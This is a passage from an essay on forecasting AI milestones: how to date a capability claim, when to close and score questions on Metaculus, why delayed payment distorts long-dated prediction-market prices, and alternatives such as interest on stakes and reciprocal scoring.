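The date is harder to settle when one product passes the tests at different times. A company might describe its system in March 2031, pass three of the tests that summer and build the model car a year later. If the system hasn't changed, the date of the March description can count. But companies often update a model without changing its name, and the March version may have been unable to build the car. The judge would then have to decide whether that version ever qualified.

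The expert panel's question has no such rule about unity. The Yang–Mills problem, another of Clay's seven, requires constructing a certain quantum theory and proving that it has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI has announced an AI-generated construction, and a group of specialists has examined it, but the mass gap remains open. If a different company's system proved the mass gap in 2028, AI would have solved the problem. The natural date to count would be the date of that proof, since the construction alone doesn't solve the problem.

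### Claims that someone withdraws

In 2024, traders on the Olympiad market noticed an online article reporting that systems from Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal level. The publisher retracted it. One trader thought the article might have been wrong, or might have appeared before DeepMind allowed the news to be published. DeepMind then announced a silver-level result.

Under a clause like Barnett's, the retracted article could supply the date for a question about silver, because it was publicly available and described a system that later turned out to qualify. If judges ignored such articles, a developer could choose its own date by having an accurate leak removed. But a judge should accept one only if it clearly described the same system, because otherwise any early rumor might count.

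A retraction causes more trouble if it comes after the ruling. Suppose Metaculus resolves Barnett's question because a developer says confidently that its system meets the criteria, and the developer later admits that it faked the tests. The ruling was reasonable given the information available at the time, so Metaculus' usual ground for correcting it doesn't clearly apply. But the date clause refers to a system judged to satisfy the criteria, and this one didn't, although a literal reader might say it did because the criteria required only a credible statement. Metaculus should reopen the question, even though it would have missed any forecasts people might have made while the question was closed.

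If the developer fixes the system and it qualifies a year later, the new version should get its own date, because keeping the original date would reward the false claim.

### Choosing between the four dates

The attainment date most accurately reflects when AI could do something. If the capability is dangerous, it is also the date a government would most want to know. A developer can't change it by delaying a press release. But the developer is usually the only source for the date, and can choose between several plausible days, such as the end of training or the first successful test. The date may also never be final, as the case of the forgotten model and the new prompt shows.

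A disclosure date is much easier to check if someone has kept a copy of the announcement, though sources can still disagree slightly. The Clay Mathematics Institute's website dates its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) to 11 September, but the institute's December update gives 10 September. A more serious weakness is that developers decide when to announce. A company could hold back a result in December to make a bet fail, or describe an unfinished system in the hope that it would later qualify.

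Using the confirmation date prevents a company from getting an early resolution just by making a claim, though the company can still delay resolution by refusing to let anyone test its system. The confirmation date also depends on how easy a result is to check. Lean made it possible to verify the Riemann proof in a day. A robot that appeared the same week might need a year of trials, and a forecaster who predicted both arrivals perfectly would then appear to have been a year too early about the robot.

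Nobody can dispute the ruling date, because the judge sets it. It is the right date to use if people care about the decision itself, as a mathematician hoping for $1 million might. Otherwise, it adds the judge's delay to the time AI took to reach the threshold. For example, OpenAI announced its gold-level IMO result in July 2025, but Manifold didn't resolve the Olympiad market until 9 December. A judge with money on the outcome could also change that outcome by delaying the ruling until after a deadline.

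Under Barnett's clause, a system counts only if its capability is confirmed, but the recorded date is the date of disclosure. This is the best available choice for most questions about AI capabilities because it excludes false claims without letting slow testing delay the date for true ones. However, it can't correct for secrecy. If developers keep their best systems private for two years, the recorded dates will lag the capabilities by two years, and forecasters will have to predict how long companies stay silent as well as how fast AI improves.

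## When should forecasting close, and how is it scored?

In the earlier example, a laboratory describes a system on 1 March 2031, testers confirm it in June, and Metaculus accepts it in September. Recording 1 March as the answer to Barnett's question is called backdating, but it does not determine which forecasts count. If forecasts made until September counted, anyone could read the test results in June, move their whole curve to 1 March and score very well for the rest of the summer. To prevent this, Metaculus also has to move the close date into the past, which is called retroactive closing.

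Closing a question retroactively changes which forecasts earn points, unlike backdating, which changes the answer. Moving the close date too far back, or only for some outcomes, gives forecasters a reason to misreport what they believe.

### Forecasts made after the news

Metaculus reports a Baseline score, which is the logarithmic score rescaled so that a yes/no forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Suppose the event in a two-year question happens after one year, but nobody closes the question for another year. A forecaster who said 50% before the event and 99.9% after it earns 0 for the first year and nearly 100 for the second, an average of about 50. To earn 50 without knowing the outcome, they would have had to say 71% from the start.

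Such points reward people for reading the news and discourage them from reporting it, even though Metaculus relies on its users to report overlooked results. Metaculus' Peer score compares each forecaster with everyone else on the question, so someone who spots such a result gains by updating quietly while the others keep their old forecasts.

Scoring should therefore stop when the outcome becomes known, which may not be the date recorded as the answer. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open closes a question on the day the event happened, even if the media reported it later, and counts forecasts only up to the day before, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The outcome of an election or a missile test usually becomes known soon after the event, but for the AI system of March 2031 the delay is three months.

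Suppose a forecaster in April 2031 thinks the system has a 60% chance of passing its tests. If a pass moves the close date back to 1 March, the April forecast will be scored only if the system fails. The forecaster will then expect the best score from putting no probability on 1 March, and readers will learn nothing about whether the laboratory's claim is credible. Metaculus lets its administrators move the close date to a time when the outcome was still uncertain. If they chose a time just before the June results, the April forecast would be scored whether the system passed or failed.

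### One question, three scoring rules

A two-year yes/no question illustrates the effect of a closing rule. A forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of the event in the first year, a 30% chance in the second and a 50% chance that it won't happen in either. For simplicity, we assume the event can happen only on the last day of a year and that everyone hears about it at once. The honest forecast during the first year is 20% + 30% = 50%.

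Let p be the forecast that stands throughout the first year. It scores ln p if the answer is yes and ln(1 − p) if it is no. The forecaster can change the forecast for the second year, so that year's score doesn't affect the best choice of p.

A closing rule decides how much weight the first-year score gets in each outcome. Multiply each outcome's probability by its weight, and call the total A for the outcomes that end in yes and B for the outcome that ends in no. The expected score from the first year is then

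A ln p + B ln(1 − p).

This is highest where its slope, A/p − B/(1 − p), is zero. That gives A(1 − p) = Bp, and so

p = A / (A + B).

**Scoring stops when the event happens, and the total score is divided by the planned two years.** The first-year forecast is in effect for one of those two years whatever happens, so its weight is always ½.

- A = 0.2 × ½ + 0.3 × ½ = 0.25
- B = 0.5 × ½ = 0.25
- p = 0.25 / 0.50 = 50%

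The best report is the honest one.

**If a question resolves yes, its close date moves back to one year before the event.** If it resolves no, the close date doesn't change. The total score is divided by two years either way. If the event happens at the end of the first year, the question closes on its opening day and no forecast counts. If it happens at the end of the second year, the question closes at the end of the first, and the first-year forecast keeps its weight of ½.

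- A = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.15
- B = 0.5 × ½ = 0.25
- p = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%

The forecaster does best to ignore the chance of an early event, because a forecast that comes true early earns nothing.

**Scores are averaged over the time the question was open.** If the event happens at the end of the first year, the question was open for only that year, so the first-year forecast's score makes up the whole average. In the other two outcomes, it makes up half.

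- A = 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.35
- B = 0.5 × ½ = 0.25
- p = 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 58%

Now the forecaster should exaggerate, because an early yes makes the first-year forecast count double.

The same method gives the best report for the second year, when the honest forecast is 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%.

| Closing rule | Best first-year report (honest: 50%) | Best second-year report (honest: 37.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the event, divide by planned time | 50% | 37.5% |
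| Close one year before a yes | 37.5% | 0% |
| Average over the time actually open | 58% | 37.5% |

The 0% arises because a forecast made in the second year counts only if the event never happens. (That the middle rule's first-year figure equals the honest second-year forecast is no accident: both leave out the chance of an event in the first year.)

This problem arises when the close date, or the divisor, depends on the answer. If the question always closed after one year, the first-year forecast would have the same weight in every outcome, and 50% would be best. The Brier score has the same problem as the logarithmic score, because the forecaster minimizes A(1 − p)² + Bp², which again gives p = A/(A + B).

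### How large the distortion gets

In the two-year example, exaggerating improves the expected score only slightly. When scores are averaged over the time the question was actually open, honestly reporting 50% gives an expected score of −0.416 from the first year, and the best report gives −0.408. The incentive to exaggerate is much stronger when an early yes would close the question after a small fraction of its planned duration.

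Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, give the example of a question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving No after a year. If scores are averaged over the time actually open, the opening forecast is the whole score in the first case and only 2/52 of it in the second. The best report is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%.

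They add a more extreme case, in which an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and can't happen later. They put the best report at 99.86%, but the same calculation gives 88%, which is still far above the actual 1% chance. Questions that run for decades have the same problem. If a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving at the end of the first year of a 40-year question, and otherwise won't arrive at all, the best first-year report is 68%.

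Sempere and Lawsen were writing about Good Judgment Open's scoring method, which multiplies a forecaster's average score by their participation rate. That rate is the share of days the question was open on which they had a forecast. Someone who forecasts from the start has a rate of 100% whether the question ends after ten days or runs for its planned hundred. Good Judgment Open still described this method in June 2024.

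It is harder to say how much forecasters respond to scoring incentives. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021, where the early forecasts looked too high. They doubted that anyone had inflated the forecasts on purpose. People may have learned from their scores what seemed to work. One question can't establish that scoring influenced the forecasts, since forecasters may have honestly overestimated the chance that he would lose office.

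The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem during the US government tournament in which its methods became known, but the other participants voted not to fix it. The company's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper score.

Metaculus explains its own choice with an employee called Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. An honest Alex forecasts 24% this week and 5% afterward. A dishonest Alex says 99% this week and then 5%. Their expected Baseline scores are:

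| How scores are averaged | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Over the time actually open | +36 | +68 |
| Over the whole planned year | +56 | +48 |

Metaculus uses the method in the bottom row. It scores every moment after an early resolution as 0 and includes those zeros in the average up to the scheduled close date. It calls this score truncation. (Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same thing under the heading "Do not truncate the participation rate", so the word is best treated with care.)

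### Metaculus' rules on closing

Metaculus did not always have a settled policy. After much argument among its users, it circulated a draft policy in 2020 that divided questions into four kinds.

| What decides the outcome | Example | When to close |
|---|---|---|
| Something at a fixed, known time | A contest between known competitors | Just before it |
| Something at an unknown time, with an outcome that probably doesn't depend on the time | Whether a rocket launch succeeds | Retroactively, before the launch |
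| An event that may or may not happen | Someone accomplishing a technical challenge | Between a half and two-thirds of the way to the resolution date, with no retroactive closing |
| A steady stream of events | Confirmed cases of an illness by a given date | Fairly freely, usually at least two-thirds of the way through |

AI capability questions belong in the third row. If the event came before the close date, Metaculus would resolve the question just before the event and award points only for the time until then.

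The advice to close so early came from an old scoring rule. Forecasters received a 50% bonus for the forecast they had in place at the close date if the question closed before it resolved. If the close date had been the deadline, they could presumably have collected the bonus by dropping their forecasts to almost 0% in the final minutes. Metaculus abolished the bonus for questions closing after 30 April 2022 and multiplied all points by 1.5 to keep totals comparable. It has since withdrawn the advice too.

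The draft had one real mistake. For questions on whether a certain number of events would happen by a deadline, it let the author specify "retroactive resolution some duration prior to crossing the threshold", to avoid awarding points when the answer was nearly certain. But only questions that resolve yes cross the threshold, so this is the rule that produced 37.5% in the two-year example.

Metaculus's current policy permits retroactive closing only if nobody knows when the event will happen and the outcome does not depend on its timing. Administrators ignore any clause in a question that calls for retroactive closing in other circumstances.

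A rocket launch shows why the exception is safe. Suppose a rocket will launch at the end of the first year (40% likely) or the second (60%), and has a 70% chance of success either way. Averaging over the time actually open gives the first-year forecast a weight of 1 for an early launch and ½ for a late one. That makes

- A = 0.7 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.49
- B = 0.3 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.21
- p = 0.49 / 0.70 = 70%.

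An early launch still doubles the forecast's weight, but it does so whether the launch succeeds or fails, so forecasters do best by reporting their true probabilities. By contrast, a question with a capability deadline can resolve early only as a yes, because a no has to wait for the deadline.

The rocket-launch exception doesn't cover some AI questions that resemble it, because their timing is related to the outcome. Suppose a question asks whether a company's next model will score at least 90% on some test when it comes out. The release date is unknown, but a model released later will probably be better. If the chance of success is 40% for a release after one year and 80% for a release after two, and both dates are equally likely, the honest forecast is 60%. But averaging the score over the time the question was actually open makes 53% the best report. The exception never applies to a question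 that asks for a date, since the timing is itself the outcome being forecast.

### "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

Metaculus' FAQ uses this question as a heading, and Sempere and Lawsen noted that new users were often surprised by their scores. If a forecaster says 80% on a two-year question and the event happens halfway through, they earn 68 points for the first year and 0 for the second, an average of 34. If they had said 20% on a question that ran to its deadline without the event, they would have earned the full 68. The two forecasts were equally confident and equally right, but the first earned half as many points because the event happened early. Metaculus acknowledges that forecasters often like retroactive closing because it would restore those points.

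An early event also shrinks penalties. Someone who said 20% beforehand loses 66 points instead of 132. Restoring the full score for early events would double both the reward and the penalty, and forecasters would pay more attention to early outcomes than their probabilities justify. Truncation also doesn't change how forecasters rank on any one question, because it divides everyone's total by the same number.

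The complaint is stronger for very long questions. Barnett's question opened on 23 August 2020. If general AI arrived on 15 April 2030, Metaculus' current estimate, the question would have run for 9.6 of its planned 179.3 years, or 5.4%. Metaculus caps the Baseline score on a date question at +183. A forecaster who held that score from the first day would finish with about +10, which is less than a mediocre result on a question that lasts a month. Someone who joined in December 2026 and did equally well would get about +3.

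A proper score stays proper when it is multiplied by any positive number fixed in advance, so Metaculus could still reward honest forecasts if it awarded a set number of points for each year a forecast stood, without dividing by 179. Long questions would then dominate the leaderboards, and a single surprise about AI could outweigh dozens of other forecasts. Metaculus can choose how many points a long question deserves, as long as the number doesn't depend on when the event happens.

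### Scoring a date

Date questions follow the same closing rules, but the score at each moment depends on a whole probability curve. In the two-year example, a forecaster's honest curve puts 20% on the first year, 30% on the second and 50% later. If scores were averaged over the time the question was open, the best-scoring curve would be 33%, 25% and 42%, which exaggerates the chance of an early arrival. If the question closed a year before the event, the best-scoring curve would be 0%, 37.5% and 62.5%.

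Metaculus measures the curve's height at the recorded date relative to the question's range, so a flat curve with no probability outside the range has a height of 1. The Baseline score is

100 × (ln(height) − ln(baseline)) / 2,

where the baseline is 0.95 if one end of the range is open, to allow for 5% beyond it. Suppose a question covers the ten years from 2027 to 2036 with an open upper end. A forecaster spreads 60% evenly over 2030 and 5% evenly over 2031. The height in 2030 is 0.6/0.1 = 6, which earns +92 if the event comes in that year. In 2031 the height is 0.5, which earns −32. An event on New Year's Day instead of New Year's Eve would cost this forecaster 124 points. Metaculus builds its curves from smooth components, so real drops are gentler, but the score still ignores how close the rest of the curve came.

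A common alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, gives credit for near misses. For each date, it takes the curve's probability that the event has happened by then, subtracts 1 if it has happened or 0 if it hasn't, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares over the whole range, so lower is better. For someone who is certain of a date, the score is the size of the error. If the event happens in mid-2030, a forecaster who was sure of mid-2031 scores 1 and one who was sure of mid-2040 scores 10, whereas the logarithmic score would treat them the same.

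Both scores are proper. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) compared them on 10,000 simulated product failures in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. Both correctly favored the simulated forecaster who had the most information and used it properly. A third score, the curve's height without the logarithm, favored a forecaster who consistently expected failures too soon. Metaculus considered switching to a score that rewards near misses, but its users were fairly evenly split in a survey, and it kept the logarithmic score.

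Metaculus' forecasters put a 2.2% probability on weakly general AI arriving after 2200, when the question's range ends. If it hasn't arrived by then, that forecast would score ln 0.022 = −3.8. Taggart and colleagues show that the other common score can also be adapted to events beyond the range, as can scores for a median date. But no proper method can score an average date when some events fall beyond the range, because the average depends on how far beyond they fall. For example, a forecaster who says only that they expect general AI "in 2050 on average" can't be fairly scored on a question that ends in 2060.

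### Scoring a single early moment

A spot score uses only the forecast in place at a chosen time, regardless of how long it stood. By default, that time is when Metaculus first reveals the community forecast, which it hides at the start so that people think for themselves. For the question about weakly general AI, Metaculus set the time for 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened. The gap was also two days for Barnett's question.

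The spot score avoids tiny scores. A forecaster who had a curve in place on 20 January 2020 can earn up to +183 whether the system arrives in 2027 or 2190, because no zeros enter the calculation. The score is also proper, since Metaculus set the time in advance and the forecast counts whatever the outcome. And it doesn't penalize someone who made a good forecast in 2020 but never had time to update it. Metaculus recognizes that penalty as a weakness of averaging over time.

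The spot score ignores forecasts made after those two days. Anyone who joined later has no spot score, however good their forecasts, and those who joined in time gain nothing by revising their forecasts afterward. The score can't be calculated until the question resolves, and even then it will show who had the best judgment in January 2020, not whose forecast to trust in 2026.

Spot scores work better on short questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes how Metaculus used them to compare AI forecasters with its professional forecasters in four quarterly tournaments. The professionals won every quarter by a wide margin.

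When Metaculus introduced its current scores, it also suggested ranking people by the forecasts they had in place 10% of the way through a question's lifetime. That gives people more time to join, but it doesn't work well for a question with a 180-year horizon. If "lifetime" means the planned one, the 10% mark falls in January 2038, more than ten years after the community expects weakly general AI to arrive, and the question would probably already be settled.

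If the spot score is taken a tenth of the way through a question's actual lifetime, forecasters can easily exploit it. A forecast made exactly one year after opening would count only if the question lasted exactly ten years, so a forecaster would do best to put all their probability on year ten. A year later, they would do best to move it all to year twenty. Scoring forecasts on calendar dates chosen when the question opens, such as every fifth January, would avoid this and let people who join later earn a spot score too.

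## What reward is left when payment is decades away?

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but it doesn't make anyone spend an evening on research. Someone who studies Barnett's question this year may wait until the 2030s, or even 2199, for a score. If they spent the same evening on a question that resolves in March, they would earn points and learn what they got wrong that month.

Points can reward quick forecasts over careful ones, even on questions that resolve soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a complaint that, under the scoring rule Metaculus used at the time, a person who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would earn more points than a person who spent an hour on one. The easiest way to collect those points was to copy the existing community forecast. When a question takes decades to resolve, nobody will learn until then which forecasts were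 careful.

Prizes lose value with delay. If money can earn 4% a year, a $1,000 prize due in 20 years is worth $1,000/1.04²⁰ = $456 today, because $456 in the bank would grow to $1,000 by then. This calculation is called discounting. The same prize due in 180 years, the horizon of the question about weakly general AI, is worth 86 cents. Astral Codex Ten suggests paying people with good records on shorter questions a flat fee for long-range forecasts, or asking them to forecast for free. A flat fee pays for the work, but it is the same whether the forecast is good or bad.

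### Buying "no" at 95 cents

On a betting site, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. People usually read a "yes" price of 5 cents as a 5% probability. Suppose that is the price for an AI milestone with a deadline 20 years away, and a trader is sure the milestone won't arrive in time. Buying "no" turns 95 cents into $1, a return of

(1/0.95)^(1/20) − 1 = 0.26% a year.

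At 4% interest, the same 95 cents would grow to $2.08. The trader therefore doesn't bet, and the price can stay at 5% even if nobody believes that is the right probability.

To earn 4% a year, the trader would have to buy "no" at 46 cents, so the "yes" price could rise to 54 cents before the bet became worthwhile. People who think the event is possible have the same problem. If a trader believes the probability is 20%, a "yes" share is worth 0.2 × 46 = 9 cents to them and a "no" share 0.8 × 46 = 37 cents. They will buy "yes" below 9 cents, buy "no" when "yes" costs more than about 63 cents, and do nothing in between.

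If money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, two people who plan to hold their shares to the end have no reason to bet against each other on anything more than about 18 years away, however strongly they disagree. Polymarket creates one "yes" and one "no" share from each dollar that traders put in. On a question 20 years away, a person certain of "yes" and a person certain of "no" would each pay at most 46 cents, which adds up to less than the dollar needed. Such markets need traders who bet for fun, hope to sell early, have no better use for the money or receive interest on it.

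Delay tends to push prices toward 50%. According to a summary in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026), *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) attributes this to the amount of money each side has to put up. Suppose the right price for "yes" is 20 cents. If the market price falls to 18, buyers of "yes" can expect to gain 11% on their money. If it rises to 22, buyers of "no" pay 78 cents and can expect to gain less than 3%. Traders therefore have more reason to correct a price that is too low than one that is too high. When the right price is above 50 cents, the reverse is true.

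### How large is the distortion?

Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* gives the example of candidates with no chance of winning an election, who often trade at 4 or 5 cents early in the race. Betting against them for a year pays about as much as a bond and is riskier.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) studied the same effect on Polymarket. For months, a "no" share on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 cost about 96 cents. Across 4,273 markets in which one side looked almost certain, that side's price was about 1.7 percentage points further below what the outcomes justified for every 100 days left until payment. Adjusting for the return traders seemed to require, which was between 3% and 7% a year depending on the method, shrank the gap by 48% to 88%. The adjustment may be too large, because some of the apparent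 discount could be real doubt about the outcome.

Older evidence points to a larger effect. Maresca cites a 2013 study by Page and Clemen of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a now-closed betting site. When more than 100 days remained, prices of 20 and 80 cents were wrong by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

The effect of delayed payment is hard to isolate in real markets because traders also know less about distant events. Maresca avoided this problem by running 400 simulated markets with language models as traders, giving them the same information whether payment was four days or two years away. In the two-year markets, traders could instead earn 8% safely or expect 20% from a risky investment. The longer wait raised the average pricing error from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points, far less than the 6 points that an extended version of Antweiler's model predicted. The share of wealth that traders kept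 in the market fell from 75% to 17%, but a few willing traders were enough to keep the price roughly right.

Language models may trade more rationally than people, and many AI questions take much longer than two years to resolve. For those longer periods, there is little evidence beyond the arithmetic.

### Interest on the stake

The simplest remedy is to pay traders interest while they wait. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US users whose monthly balance averages at least $250. For someone who could earn 4% elsewhere, this removes most of the distortion. The table shows how high the "yes" price could go before a trader certain of "no" would bet against it.

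| Years until payment | No interest | 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 5 | 18 cents | 2 cents |
| 10 | 32 cents | 5 cents |
| 20 | 54 cents | 9 cents |

In Maresca's simulation, paying interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to delay and raised the share of wealth in the two-year markets from 17% to 62%.

The last column assumes a constant rate for 20 years, but Kalshi can change the rate at any time. It was 4.05% when the company announced the scheme in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. Kalshi also pays interest on a position's current value, not on what the trader paid. In Maresca's example, a trader spends $500 on shares that then halve in price, and earns interest on only $250. This particularly hurts traders who bet against popular opinion and have to wait years to be proved right.

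Polymarket offers a 4.00% "holding reward", but only in markets it selects. In March 2026, the list in Polymarket's *What are we doing?* had 13 events, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine. None was about AI, and none was more distant than the 2028 US presidential election. The reward could even make other markets worse. Gebele and Matthes point out that a trader can collect 4% with little risk by holding both "yes" and "no" in a selected market, and may then demand a higher return before betting anywhere else. They have not clearly seen this effect in the data so far.

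### Stakes held in investments

Antweiler proposed that a market's operator invest traders' money in a diversified portfolio, so that the winner receives the stakes plus any returns. But the reward for forecasting may still be small compared with the reward for investing. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an index fund growing at 5% a year multiplies money by 131 over a century. Correcting a 5% error in a market's price raises that to 138, but finding shares that grow at 6% a year raises it to 339.

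The outcome of an AI question may also be correlated with the stock market, a problem that a commenter raised under *janpro's Shortform*. Suppose everyone thinks general AI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, and expects an index fund to quadruple if it does and double if it doesn't. If winners are paid in fund shares, a winning "yes" bet pays twice as much money as a winning "no" bet. Traders who want the most money on average will bid the price of "yes" up to 67%, although they all believe the probability is 50%.

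Long Bets already invests its stakes in a fund. Each side pays at least $200 when the bet begins. The winner's charity receives both stakes and half of the growth, and the Long Now Foundation receives the other half. *The Million Dollar Long Bet* explains that paying charities instead of the bettors avoids laws against wagering.

*Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) examines how sure a bettor must be for a bet to earn their charity more than a charitable investment account would. If both funds grow at 4% a year, a Long Bets stake grows at 2% after Long Now takes its share. Over 20 years, $1,000 would become $2,191 in the account, while a winning bet would pay $2,972, so the bettor would need a 74% chance of winning to break even. After about 36 years, even a bettor certain to win would do no better than the account.

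Long Bets can still attract people who want to argue in public under their own names. But its odds are always even, so readers can't infer a probability from the stakes.

### Loans and early refunds

Manifold lends traders back the play money they have bet. The daily loan is 1% of whatever remains locked in the bet, according to Zero Expectation's *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*. At that rate, a trader would get back half the stake in 69 days and 97% in a year, so a 20-year bet would cost little more than a one-year bet.

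Limits on borrowing weaken this remedy. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) caps a user's total loans at their net worth, although some paid subscriptions raise this limit, and caps loans on any one market at 5% of net worth. Once traders reach the overall limit, a long bet again takes money they could use elsewhere. One trader at the limit complained that they could see a return of more than 5% on a three-year market but had no way to invest. Manifold also offers margin loans at 0.03% a day, but the interest over three years would be about a third of the amount borrowed.

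Manifold had briefly paid 5% annual interest as well. It stopped partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

On some questions with several possible answers, Polymarket can return part of a stake early. Suppose a question divides the next 20 years into five periods and adds "later" as a sixth answer. A trader who holds "no" on all five periods must win at least four of those bets, because the milestone can't first arrive in two different periods. Polymarket can therefore exchange the five shares for $4 in cash and one "yes" share on "later". Using a formula from Gebele and Matthes, a trader certain of "later" could pay an average of 89 cents for each "no" share and still earn 4% a year on the money that stays locked. The "yes" price for an impossible period could then average only about 11 cents, instead of 54 cents in an ordinary market. (This ignores fees.)

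### Selling before the end

Traders can profit by selling before the question resolves. In Astral Codex Ten's example, someone pays 50 cents for "yes" on whether the world will warm by at least two degrees between 2021 and 2121. After ten years of rapid warming, other people come to agree, and the price rises to 80 cents. The trader sells 90 years before the question resolves, for a return of 4.8% a year.

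Traders can profit before a question resolves only if information arrives gradually. Little that happens this decade will help anyone predict who will win the US presidential election of 2100. AI questions are better suited to early trading because new models and test results come out every few months. A trader who had foreseen the latest shift in Metaculus' forecast for general AI could have profited from a similar market within a year.

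But at 4% interest, even a guaranteed dollar in 90 years is worth only 3 cents today, so anyone who buys the share for 80 cents must expect to resell it. If the stakes earn nothing while they are locked up, reselling moves money between traders but doesn't make them richer as a group. The chance of early profit gives well-informed traders a reason to take part, but traders as a group still lose the interest they could have earned elsewhere.

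Selling can also be difficult. Kalshi warns on its *Portfolio* page that the value it displays for a position isn't a guaranteed sale price. In Maresca's two-year markets, the final gap between the best offers to buy and sell was 2.7 cents without interest and 2.3 cents with it, compared with about 1 cent in the four-day markets.

A platform could instead settle bets at regular intervals. If "yes" rises from 30 to 40 cents during a year, the platform would pay each holder 10 cents and take the same amount from the other side. Traders would need to commit money for only one year at a time. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) includes this among several ways to score predictions without waiting decades for an answer, but says the results should be labeled provisional. The yearly payments would reward people for predicting the next settlement price, whether or not that price was sensible.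 A trader with a large position could also profit by pushing the price up just before each settlement.

### Will the money arrive, and will it matter?

All these remedies depend on the platform's survival. If it has a 2% chance of failing each year and traders lose everything when it does, an otherwise certain dollar due in 20 years is worth 30 cents today instead of 46. A commenter on Manifold's post advised another user against buying a subscription because "they'll be gone in a year". Two people can bet privately without a platform and pay only at the end, but then each has to trust the other to pay in 20 years.

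Money may also be worth less to the winner in some futures than in others. Suppose everyone sees a 20% chance of an AI transformation so large that an extra dollar would be worth only a tenth as much. Ignoring delay, a "yes" share is worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and a "no" share is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The "yes" price would then be 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%, even though everyone puts the chance at 20%. This makes the transformation look too unlikely, whereas delay usually makes unlikely events look too likely, and the price alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

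Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody could collect on "yes". *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) describes a Manifold market that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 30%, and attributes the figure to locked capital. With about six years left, buying "no" at 70 cents would have returned about 6% a year, so locked capital can explain the price only if traders expected to earn more than that on other bets. Some may have bought "yes" to express a fear, using play money they didn't mind losing.

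### What can a long-dated AI price tell a reader?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists locked capital among the main weaknesses of prediction markets on distant questions. It adds that people with a stake in AI companies may want to move prices to influence what others believe about AI timelines, and that a rich trader can do this most easily in a market with few traders. Locked capital makes this manipulation harder to correct. If someone pushes a one-month market from 10% to 30%, others can profit quickly by pushing it back. In a 20-year market that pays no interest, they might earn more by leaving their money in the bank.

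Locked capital affects only sites where people stake something, though Sarma and colleagues discuss Metaculus and betting markets together. Metaculus forecasters can enter a 1% forecast on a distant question without putting up any money, but they have little reason to work hard on it.

How closely a market price matches a probability therefore depends on how long the money will be locked, whether it earns interest and how many people are trading. A price of 5% is compatible with a probability of almost zero if there are 20 years left and no interest, but with a month left it is much stronger evidence that traders consider the event possible. Prices can also change without any news. The "yes" price of an event that nobody expects drifts down as the deadline approaches, because waiting costs traders less, and this can look like growing pessimism about AI.

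The 2025 forecasts for Kurzweil's wager with Kapor were 60% on Manifold and 85% in Metaculus' *Will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020). If Manifold's traders also believed 85% but wanted a return of 4% a year until the end of 2029, they would have paid about 71 cents for "yes". By this rough estimate, delay can explain a little over half of the gap. The rest may reflect the difference in crowd size (63 traders on Manifold, 524 forecasters on Metaculus) or doubt that the Long Now Foundation would ever declare Kurzweil the winner.

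## Can forecasts be judged before the question resolves?

Metaculus may not resolve Barnett's question about general AI until the end of the next century. To score or pay its forecasters sooner, an organizer has to compare their forecasts with a substitute for the outcome. Researchers have tried using other people's forecasts, the judgment of a future panel and the results of questions that resolve earlier.

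### Predicting other forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters try to predict what another group of forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a version that works like this:

1. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Each person submits a forecast, knowing that the goal is to match the median forecast of the other team.
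3. The organizer pays each person a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and that median.

Suppose one team's median probability of general AI before 2040 is 60%. If a person on the other team said 55%, the squared distance from that median is 0.0025. For a person who said 30%, it is 0.09. The organizer can calculate both scores the same day.

It isn't obvious that rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers should produce good forecasts. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious research, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Any matching answer wins, so all three could answer 0 and still get the prize.

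But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the research, the only way to match that person's answer is to do the research too. This assumes that careful researchers reach the same answer and the prize is worth the effort.

A more general version of the argument gives each forecaster two motives: being right and matching the others. Let T be the forecaster's best estimate of the truth and G their best guess of the others' average forecast. If α is how much they care about the truth and π is the size of the prize for matching, their best forecast is

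(αT + πG) / (α + π).

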